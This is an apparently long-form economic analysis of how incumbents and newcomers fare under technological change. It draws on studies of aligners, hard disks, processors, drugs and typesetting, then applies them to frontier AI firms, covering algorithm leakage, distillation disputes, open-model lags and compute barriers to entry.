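Henderson and Clark trace these mistakes to the way firms organise themselves around a design that has stopped changing. Engineers specialise in one component, talk mainly to the colleagues whose work used to affect theirs, and learn what they can safely ignore. GCA's engineers could improve each part of the stepper, but Nikon had improved how the parts interacted, which few engineers at GCA were responsible for. Kasper also had other troubles, including several changes of top management, so its case is not a clean test of the theory.

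Weak incentives might also explain why leaders fall behind. *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (Henderson, 1993) tested both explanations on the same industry and found evidence for each. Established firms invested as economic theory predicts, but their research on radical changes was also less productive than the newcomers'. Most of the race models assume equal research ability, so they leave out this difference in productivity.

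Some of the newcomers to aligners were large companies. Canon and Nikon already made cameras and lenses, and Perkin-Elmer made optical instruments. All three had plenty of money and relevant skills.

### Hard disks

Makers of hard disk drives went through similar upheavals as disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. Only about half of the established firms moved to a new size, and those that did moved about two years later than newcomers. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) asked how much of this delay came from the replacement effect, which he calls cannibalisation.

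An earlier draft, Igami (2013), also titled *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, describes the method in detail. The data came from annual trade reports covering 178 manufacturers over 23 years, and the analysis focused on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami first used prices and shipments to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. From this he inferred production costs and the profits firms would earn with any given number of competitors. He then searched for the one-off costs of entry and innovation that best explained when firms entered, switched or left.

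Igami used the model to remove one motive at a time. To remove cannibalisation, he split each incumbent into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. To remove preemption, he made firms ignore the effect of their own decisions on their rivals. The table gives the draft's results. The gap is the percentage of newcomers that had adopted the new drive minus the percentage of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

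| Version of the model | Gap in adoption (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All motives included | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No preemption | 16.5 |
| Equal one-off costs for incumbents and newcomers | 51.7 |

Cannibalisation therefore accounted for about half of the gap in the draft paper and at least 57% of it in the published version. Preemption narrowed the gap, as the auction model predicts, but didn't close it. The motive to preempt also faded once a dozen firms were selling the new drives, and an incumbent's chance of adopting them in a given year fell from a peak of 37% in 1988 to about 1%.

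The costs in the last row are harder to interpret. In the model's units, adopting the new drive cost an incumbent 1.99 and a newcomer 4.60, but the newcomer's figure includes the cost of entering the industry. A firm could recover about 4.00 by leaving the industry, so Igami suggests that the remaining 0.60 might be what the innovation itself cost a newcomer. If so, newcomers were better at innovating, and incumbents' large cost advantage came from already having a business.

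Clayton Christensen's *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) gives a different reason for the delays. Leading disk makers worked hard on the technology their best customers wanted, and so neglected emerging markets where newcomers were selling drives with new designs. Those drives improved quickly, and the newcomers eventually took over the established markets too. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a firm worried about cannibalisation understands the new product and holds it back, while Christensen's firms paid too little attention to the people who would buy it.

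Despite this turnover, the number of global disk makers fell from about a dozen to three between 1996 and 2016. Igami and Uetake (2020) studied this consolidation in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*. Their model implies that innovation rises as the first few competitors are added, then changes little with more. They concluded that authorities should block mergers once three or fewer firms remain, which is roughly the existing rule of thumb. Their 2016 draft had put the threshold at five, so the number depends a lot on how one builds the model.

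### Intel and AMD

Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold 95% of the main processors in personal computers. From 1993 to 2004, Intel spent 11% of its revenue on research and AMD spent 20%. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) built a model of this market in which both firms set prices and research budgets while customers decide when to upgrade. They fitted the model to the prices, sales and speed improvements of those 12 years, then simulated the market as if AMD had never existed.

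Without AMD, Intel's processors would have improved 4.2% faster, but prices would have been 50% higher and consumers $12 billion a year worse off. Intel alone would have spent about $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice the $830 million that the two firms spent together when they competed.

Without competition from AMD, Intel would have innovated faster, because processors last for years. In 2004, 82% of personal computer purchases replaced an older machine, so Intel had to compete with processors it had already sold. It could win those customers again only by offering something better, and as a monopoly it could have charged more for each improvement. If first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, competition would have produced faster progress than monopoly.

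Copying also changes the result. Intel and AMD licensed many of each other's technologies, which helped whichever firm was behind to catch up. Goettler and Gordon simulated two equally capable firms with varying amounts of copying. At the level they estimated for Intel and AMD, a monopoly innovated about 25% faster than the two firms. When they cut copying to 40% of that level, the two firms innovated 11% faster than a monopoly, because each kept more of the benefit of its own research. With no copying, one firm eventually fell so far behind that it gave up, and the other then put less effort into innovating.

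These figures come from simulations, because no one has observed Intel without AMD. The 4.2% increase in innovation under monopoly is also small enough that different assumptions about customers could reverse it. In one version, where the firms set prices without considering how today's sales reduce tomorrow's demand, the duopoly innovated faster. Consumers were estimated to lose from a monopoly even when it innovated faster, because higher prices outweighed the benefit of faster progress.

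### Drugs

A first-in-class drug acts on a molecule that no approved drug has targeted before. *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022* (Okuyama, 2023) identified 168 among 461 drugs that United States regulators approved in those years. Small and medium-sized firms created 49% of the first-in-class drugs approved from 2011 to 2014 and 62% of those approved from 2019 to 2022. Nine of these firms created more than one, and each used a single type of technology, such as gene therapy or antibodies, for all its drugs. A small firm could therefore lead on one approach without matching a large company's whole research programme.

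Small firms have a smaller role in other counts. *Forward or Backward* found that firms with up to 1,000 employees developed 41% of first-in-class small-molecule drugs, the only type it covers. *Provenance and Clinical Benefit of Medicines Introduced to the French Market* examined 632 medicines from 2008 to 2018 and found that biotechnology companies originated 16% and the pharmaceutical industry 55%. The French study includes many medicines that aren't first-in-class, and it groups companies by type instead of size. Small firms seem to contribute most when a drug works in a new way.

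A newly discovered drug still has to be tested and sold, so a company that already knows how to run trials and has a sales force can offer a small discoverer a great deal. Bringing a drug to market takes 12 years on average and costs more than $1 billion, according to *Investigating the Food and Drug Administration Biotherapeutics Review and Approval Process*. *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries* counted 898 trials behind the 34 new drugs that large companies sponsored and US regulators approved in 2012 and 2014, or about 26 per drug. But the same study shows that those 34 were only 43% of the 79 new drugs approved in those two years, so smaller companies often reached approval without giving up control.

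Large companies can also buy a discovery to stop its development. Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug, Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other serious conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and didn't develop it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) investigated how common this is by following more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any change of owner. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition through the same biological mechanism.

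After an acquisition, drug projects that would compete with one of the buyer's own drugs were 23.4% less likely to continue than projects that would not. The difference was concentrated where few other drugs competed and where the buyer's patent had a long time left, because a new rival would cost the buyer most there. Acquisitions of competing projects also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify American competition authorities.

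The pattern also appeared when the acquired company had just one drug, so it probably isn't just a result of buyers acquiring several projects and keeping only the best. Before the acquisitions, the projects' development had kept pace with the others, which gave no sign that they were failing. Only 22% of the acquired firms' inventors went on to work for the buyer, and Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that buyers used the technology in new projects, so a desire for the scientists or the technology doesn't seem to explain the pattern either.

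"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that 5.3 to 7.4% of acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. Most deals therefore had some other purpose. Even the killer acquisitions have an ambiguous overall effect on society. Patients lose a possible treatment, but the chance of selling to a large company may encourage people to start drug firms. It may also encourage them to work on drugs that threaten an existing product, because those are the ones an incumbent will pay to stop.

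### Typesetting machines

Makers of typesetting machines survived some technological changes that should have ruined them. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the industry from 1886 to 1990, as its technology changed radically several times. Established firms invested in the new machines but often built inferior versions. Tripsas argues that their results also depended on specialised complementary assets, which are things a firm needs to profit from an invention and its competitors can't easily get. Someone who judged the firms by investment or technical skill alone would have been wrong about which ones would prosper.

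Fonts were such an asset, because a customer with a large collection of them had a reason to stay with the same manufacturer. *Fonts were not always universal*, an account of the later machines, explains that manufacturers copied one another's typefaces but deliberately made each font work only on their own equipment. Copying a typeface therefore didn't give a manufacturer access to its rival's customers.

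Font libraries had protected manufacturers through several changes of machine, but that protection ended in the 1980s. Adobe's PostScript, a computer language for describing printed pages, let the same font work on any compatible printer, so a font library no longer tied customers to a particular machine. According to Typotheque's *New Faces*, by 1988 anybody with the right desktop software could make type.

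### What an invention does to a firm's other assets

Established firms generally did better when the new technology still needed something they had and newcomers couldn't easily get. Typesetter manufacturers had their fonts, and large drug companies had experience with clinical trials and the staff to sell new drugs. The leading aligner makers had existing customers, but these chip manufacturers would buy whichever machine worked best. The aligner makers' knowledge of the old design became a handicap, and Canon and Nikon already had the skill with lenses that the new machines required.

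But a firm with useful assets may not use them. Established disk makers could apparently adopt new drives more cheaply than newcomers could enter with them, yet about half never did. An incumbent can earn more from an invention if its existing assets are still useful, but it has less reason to pursue one that would replace its current profits. Killer acquisitions are an extreme case, in which the acquiring firm could develop the new product but earns more by not doing so.

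By this standard, most recent advances in AI should help incumbents. A better training method generally uses the same chips and much of the same data, and produces a model a firm can sell to its existing customers. Reinforcement learning made large data centres more valuable, because it gave firms another profitable way to use them.

An algorithm that reached the frontier with a hundredth of the compute would be more dangerous to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic might then owe more under its long-term computing contracts than it could earn from the chips, although cheaper models could attract enough new users to keep the chips busy. Even if they didn't, both firms would still have customers that a newcomer lacked. To remove that advantage too, the algorithm would have to come with an easy way for those customers to switch, as PostScript gave typesetters' customers.

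### How closely does AI resemble these industries?

Reasoning models are probably AI's closest equivalent to an architectural innovation. They combined two familiar technologies, transformers and reinforcement learning, in a new way, and firms had to reorganise training around it. Anthropic may have been late to use the method at large scale, yet it stayed among the three leaders, and no newcomer took over as Canon and Nikon did in photolithography.

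AI firms may recognise such changes more easily than Kasper did because they compare their models on the same public tests. A firm can't easily dismiss a competitor's model as a copy when that model scores 15 points higher than its own. But if the tests don't measure the strengths of a new kind of model, they could still mislead firms about it, much as Kasper's checks missed the important part of Canon's machine.

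Cannibalisation is probably weaker in AI than it was in hard disks. A disk maker had to reconfigure the parts and build new assembly lines for each disk size, while an AI firm can run a new model on the chips that ran the old one. OpenAI and Anthropic also replace their best models every few months, so they are used to making their products obsolete. But a firm might hesitate to adopt a new method that would make answers so cheap that its revenue fell.

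Because AI moves faster, a slow incumbent could lose its position quickly. A two-year delay, normal for an established disk maker, would cover most of the time since the first reasoning models appeared. But a newcomer also has less time to build data centres and find customers before the incumbents respond. AI firms have usually closed technical gaps in months. In chip lithography, Canon's proximity aligner succeeded in the late 1970s, and years later Nikon's main rival was still struggling to match Nikon's stepper.

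Intel's situation is a poor guide to whether competition speeds up AI research, because AI differs from processors in two ways that have opposite effects in Goettler and Gordon's model. AI has had many first-time buyers, which favours competition. But customers usually pay for AI as they use it, so OpenAI doesn't have to persuade them to replace a model they already own. This resembles shortening a processor's useful life, which reduced innovation more under competition than under monopoly. Copying is a more useful comparison. AI firms learn from one another's papers and products without the formal licences that Intel and AMD had, which may keep followers in the race while reducing what a leader gains from a discovery.

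Drug research is like AI in that small specialised teams can find new ideas that take a much larger organisation to exploit. After a discovery, though, drug firms need years of trials because regulators demand evidence that a medicine is safe and works. An AI developer needs compute and customers, but it can put a model on the market within weeks of finishing it.

Patents matter even more, because a patent on a molecule gives a small drug firm something to sell and lets the buyer stop everyone else from using it. A company that bought an AI laboratory to suppress its algorithm would have trouble doing so, since the researchers could leave and other firms could find a similar method. When a new technology makes an incumbent's core knowledge obsolete, Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) advise the incumbent to work with newcomers if intellectual property is well protected and to acquire them if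 it isn't. If that advice is sound, weak protection for algorithms would push AI incumbents toward buying small laboratories, though mainly to use their ideas and staff.

In AI, as in typesetting, copying a product doesn't necessarily win its customers. Companies build software around a particular model, train their staff to use it and connect it to private data. These ties hold customers less tightly than incompatible fonts did, as the easy switching on OpenRouter shows. But the more work an AI system does inside a company, the harder it may be to replace, even if a competitor's model is slightly better.

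Henderson and Clark picked aligners partly because they offered several examples of architectural innovation hurting established firms. Hard disks became famous for a similar reason, so both industries make newcomers look more successful than a random sample would. Four changes of leader in one small equipment market can show that experienced firms sometimes fail despite heavy spending, but not how often. The disk and drug studies are better evidence about motives because their data include firms that adapted and projects that continued, though neither industry had a product that could help invent its successor.

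## Can a frontier firm keep a new algorithm to itself?

A new algorithm is information, and any number of firms can use it once they know it. AI firms rarely have patents strong enough to stop rivals from using it, so an inventor's advantage lasts only until its rivals catch up. The algorithm in the earlier example saved Anthropic nearly $1 billion a quarter. If rivals needed four months to copy it, Anthropic would have a cost advantage worth about $1.3 billion. After that, Anthropic would still save the money, but so would its rivals, and competition might lead them to pass the savings on to customers.

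### Papers, people and published models

Publishing a paper is the simplest way to give an algorithm away. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built the first GPT on it a year later. The leading firms have since become much more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, the data and the training method, and cited competition as one reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

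Universities and Chinese firms still publish a lot. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, traces one idea from a paper to frontier models. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, which need less computation than the step they replace, in which a transformer relates each word to the others. Moonshot developed a similar design and used it in Kimi K3, its flagship model of July 2026. Alibaba's latest models use a related one.

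Researchers also take what they know to their next job. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since the 1870s, so a researcher there can move straight to a rival. British law allows more of these clauses. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year, long enough for much of what they knew to go out of date.

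A Californian firm can still sue over trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, whom it accused of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain its secrets, which OpenAI denied. Such suits work best when somebody has taken files. The law doesn't stop researchers from using their general skills, or a rival from working out the same method independently. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes Silicon Valley researchers going home and chatting with friends about their models' latest technical secrets, but it is hard to prove that a remark about a failed experiment shaped a competitor's model.

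Firms that publish a model's weights let anyone inspect its design, run it and train it further, though the weights don't reveal the training data or failed experiments. Lambert thinks most Chinese developers began publishing weights because they needed users and attention, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Even if a firm leaks nothing, releasing a product shows rivals what is possible. In an earlier example, a laboratory spent $1 million testing 50 ideas at $20,000 each to find the one that worked. If the finished product lets a rival narrow those ideas to five, the rival needs to spend at most $100,000. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the real example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

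### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. It disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published charts showing that accuracy on mathematics problems rose steadily with more training and more time spent on each problem. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the model's size. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to keep the full text from competitors. But any competitor could see from the charts that the approach worked and would work better with more computing power.

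DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model ready ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview and 46 days after the full o1, it published the weights of R1 and a paper that described the training in detail.

DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had released the month before. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, it gave V3 problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the program scored them for correctness and format. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

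advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With this training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 16% to 71%. For R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples at the start and more training afterward, partly to make the reasoning readable. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, where o1 scored 79.2%, and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, where o1 scored 75.7%.

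Nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely DeepSeek's method resembles the one behind o1. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before the o1 preview came out, so it didn't get the algorithm from OpenAI. It probably learned from OpenAI where to apply it. OpenAI kept its method secret but still lost most of its advantage to DeepSeek within months. DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is right. DeepSeek then published much of what OpenAI had withheld, including two approaches that hadn't worked.

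DeepSeek was an unusually well-prepared follower because it already had a strong general model and a suitable algorithm. It also hadn't caught up with OpenAI's research, since OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, a month before R1 appeared.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower can get some of the benefit of a secret algorithm without learning what it is, by training on the answers of the model it produced. This is a form of distillation, which originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next word. Closed models don't normally reveal those probabilities, so the term now usually means training on text that a stronger model wrote, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

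In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The developers wanted Claude's skills in programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can provide the scores for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

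Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of text in this way. About 4 billion are enough to transfer much of R1's ability to a smaller model. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it collected only a little over 1 billion, so Anthropic's figures are much stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek. But the figures cover only Claude, and only the accounts that Anthropic caught.

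American security agencies have gone further. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 described distillation as the core of Chinese firms' strategy. The advisory lists twelve American models as ones DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1. DeepSeek may have used those eight for later versions of its models, but they can't explain how R1 matched o1.

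The agencies also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the strongest open-weight model yet when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. Fable 5 had come out only 37 days earlier. That was enough time to use Fable's answers in post-training, but hardly enough to pretrain such a large model on them.

Several researchers told the South China Morning Post that evidence for the charge was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Lambert concluded from K3's quality that distillation had contributed relatively little, if anything. Moonshot credits a new design and better training and data, which together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's answers are a very good starting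 point for teaching a model to reason, but argues that Chinese firms would not slow down much without them. One reason is that reinforcement learning depends on a model's own attempts at a problem, which a stronger model can't supply.

Moonshot released an improved model, K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) takes this as proof that Chinese models don't depend on distillation. The release is decent evidence that Moonshot doesn't need a constant supply of Claude's answers, but Moonshot could have reused data it already had or found a way around the defences.

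Moonshot has a reason to deny copying, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot and supports restrictions on selling chips to China. Most likely, distillation saves followers a good deal of time on particular skills but explains only a small part of what the strongest Chinese models can do. It is also becoming harder to trace distillation to its source, because developers now distill from open models too. According to Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines used text from an earlier Kimi model to begin the post-training of its own model, Inkling.

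### How long does a lead last?

Open-weight models provide a rough measure, because anyone can test them and compare them with older closed models. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months in October 2025, before it reached the four months mentioned earlier. For newer models, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated K3's lag on two indexes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a third index and counted the days between the release of a model's weights and the first public closed model with the same score.

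| Open-weight models compared | Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | Epoch AI's index | 3 months |
| Best models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Epoch AI's index | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (scaling01) | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (scaling01) | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
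| Kimi K3, July 2026 (Raschka) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (Raschka) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |

K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no better open model had appeared. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since October 23, so counting from that date would shorten the original lag to 52 days.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. Artificial Analysis gives more than half the weight in its Intelligence Index to short programming tasks and work by AI agents, which Moonshot's models are good at. On hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers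 can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will do on unfamiliar work.

Scores can also converge when abilities don't. Suppose the leader gets 90% on an exam and the follower 80%, and a year later they get 99% and 98%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to one, but the follower still makes twice as many mistakes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores with an upper limit always converge in the long run, even if the leader's training compute keeps growing faster than the follower's. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader's advantage can persist or grow.

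All the lags in the table measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. If the leader improves by 20 points a year and the follower by 10, a follower five points behind is where the leader was three months ago. But the follower will need six months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader will have gained another 10 points.

Backward-looking lags also leave out models that the leader hasn't released. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. When Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, only selected organisations could use it. Scaling01 forecast in July that Chinese developers would match it 6.6 to 12.5 months after the announcement. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro six and a half months after the announcement. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable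 as Mythos Preview, so Moonshot seems to have matched or slightly beaten the early end of that forecast, at least by that measure.

The lag between a leader's model and a follower's is longer than the time it takes to learn an algorithm, since the follower must also train a new model. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative figure for a training run. If that is realistic, a firm that trails by three or four months must have been working on similar ideas before each release, rather than starting to copy afterward.

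### Can firms with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI in April 2026, considers whether firms at such a disadvantage can make up for it by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Any of these would narrow the gap only if it helped the poorer firm more, because a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

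Ho doubts that firms with fewer chips can catch up by inventing better algorithms. A shortage of chips pushes firms such as DeepSeek to take risks on efficient designs, but richer firms can run more experiments and gain more from algorithms that work best at scale. They can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leaders also copy their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their staff. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that firms that copy still have to pay for research.

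Distillation is the exception, since the firm with the weaker model has more to learn. Ho guesses, from patchy evidence, that it reduces the compute needed severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. However, the model being trained can't be too small. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, close to R1's own 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

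That guess is roughly consistent with the measured lags. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, for a combined twelvefold gain. A firm with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be about 11 months behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed to a third, it would be about six months behind. Training compute has grown more slowly lately, which would lengthen both lags, while faster progress in methods would shorten them.

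K3 and K3.1 Pro came out after Ho's essay and did better than one would expect from it. In February 2026 Lambert thought that open models would most likely stay six to nine months behind, but after K3 he put the gap at three to five. He suggests that catching up is cheaper than pushing into the unknown, and that Chinese firms can put more of their chips into training because they have fewer customers to serve. The gap in research compute may therefore be smaller than the gap in total spending. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index at its launch, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

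### Leaks work against newcomers too

Leaks help a small firm when someone else makes the discovery and hurt it when the discovery is its own. Suppose an incumbent has ten times an entrant's compute and equally good methods. If the incumbent finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 and keeps it secret, its effective advantage rises to a hundredfold. If the method leaks, the advantage returns to tenfold, and the entrant can still compete.

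Now suppose the entrant finds the method. If it can keep the method secret, it draws level with the incumbent, because the better method exactly makes up for its smaller computers. Once the incumbent copies the method, the entrant is ten times behind again, or further if the method works better at larger scale. Leaks therefore help followers keep up, but they also make it harder for a follower to take the lead with a single idea.

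Small firms often speed up the spread of their own methods. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights and many of their methods, which brings them users and a reputation, but OpenAI and Anthropic can read those papers too. An entrant that publishes nothing still needs revenue, and selling access to its model gives rivals a chance to distil it. It could avoid that by keeping the model private, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had revenue from other products.

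## Can an entrant with a better idea reach the frontier?

The British company EMI brought its CT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body, to the United States in 1973. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover. The machine was much more sophisticated than ordinary hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's main features. Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare.

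The economist David Teece uses EMI's story to illustrate a theory he first published in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986). When an invention is easy to copy, much of the profit tends to go to firms that own the complementary assets, even if they invented nothing. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the article, defines an asset as generic if it needs no tailoring to the invention, like most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory. Inventors can usually rent generic assets, but specialised ones are harder to rent because their owner must invest in something that could become worthless if the deal fails. If incumbents control all the specialised assets and anyone can copy the invention, the incumbents could take all the profit.

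Teece thought assets such as factories and sales networks mattered much less before an industry settled on a standard design. At that stage, firms compete over what the product should be, and they sell too few units to justify expensive specialised equipment. Once one design wins, they compete on price and volume, and a newcomer needs factories and sales networks that match its rivals'. The transformer looks like AI's winning design, but a very different successor could lead firms to compete over design again.

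### The assets an AI firm needs

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's theory to AI. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep capable newcomers out for long, but they still expect a few firms to dominate, because those firms will control six complementary assets:

- computing power for training
- the systems needed to serve a model to many users
- safety and governance procedures
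- benchmarks for measuring models
- training data that isn't public
- feedback from users that improves the model

Most newcomers would then build applications on the leaders' models, much as app developers build on Apple's and Google's phone software.

Some of these barriers are weak. Anyone can run a public benchmark, and Azoulay and colleagues say it is too early to tell whether user feedback will give large firms a lasting advantage. Computing power is a stronger barrier but close to generic in Teece's terms. A data centre that trains transformers can usually train something else, so computing power keeps newcomers out only while it is scarce.

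Revenue has become as concentrated as they predicted, though much of it goes to firms that didn't start with these assets. Microsoft and Amazon had data centres and business customers long before OpenAI and Anthropic did. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic lead in revenue, and they own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The hardware's owners still receive a large share of that revenue. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about 60% of what it would earn in a quarter at its July rate.

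Azoulay and colleagues also describe what happened when newcomers got a good model for free. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's Llama model online. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. But customers kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leak helped many more groups develop models, but it didn't give them what they needed to challenge the leaders.

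Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that new techniques could make today's assets less valuable. The assets that eventually matter most may not exist yet, so the future leaders could include firms founded after they wrote. Even then, they would expect only a few firms to lead.

### Can an inventor build faster than an incumbent can copy?

Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong writer who questioned Anthropic's compute figures, argues that an entrant's better algorithm would end up helping the incumbents. He claims that a method that beats the established one with little compute will do even better with more. To get that compute, the entrant would need a data centre. A campus that draws one gigawatt, about the largest due for completion in 2026, costs about $45 billion and takes one to two years to build, so even an entrant with a government's money would have to wait. By then, the incumbents would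 have copied the method and run it in their existing data centres.

Nesov's example is reasoning models, which every leading developer adopted soon after o1. He expects the barrier to entry to rise as individual companies move to campuses of about five gigawatts, at a cost of roughly $200 billion.

The entrant in the earlier example, with a tenth of an incumbent's compute, catches up when it finds a tenfold better method. If the incumbent needs four months to copy the method and the entrant needs 18 to build a comparable data centre, the entrant is level for four months and then ten times behind for 14. If the entrant could rent as much compute as the incumbent has within three months, it would have a tenfold lead for one month before the incumbent copied the method.

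The first step of the argument fits the evidence on transformers, whose advantage grew with scale. It might not hold for a method that depends mainly on something other than compute. For example, if a system had to learn from robots handling real objects, the time the robots needed to gather experience might limit its progress, and a larger data centre would help much less. Nobody has yet reached the frontier with such a method.

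The building time is easier to dispute. xAI says it took 122 days to install its first 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 2024. An entrant can also rent computing power. The start-up Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for it at one of SpaceX's data centres, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts for six new AI labs. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 70,000 to 100,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in four to six weeks. If Anthropic's account of its 2026 models is right, most of them needed less computing than that.

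A well-funded entrant can rent enough compute for one very large training run, but matching the compute an incumbent uses for research and serving customers is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s (range 0.8 to 1.7 million) and OpenAI about 1.7 million. Rented compute can also be withdrawn. Reflection leases its compute from SpaceX, which owns Reflection's competitor xAI, and either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice.

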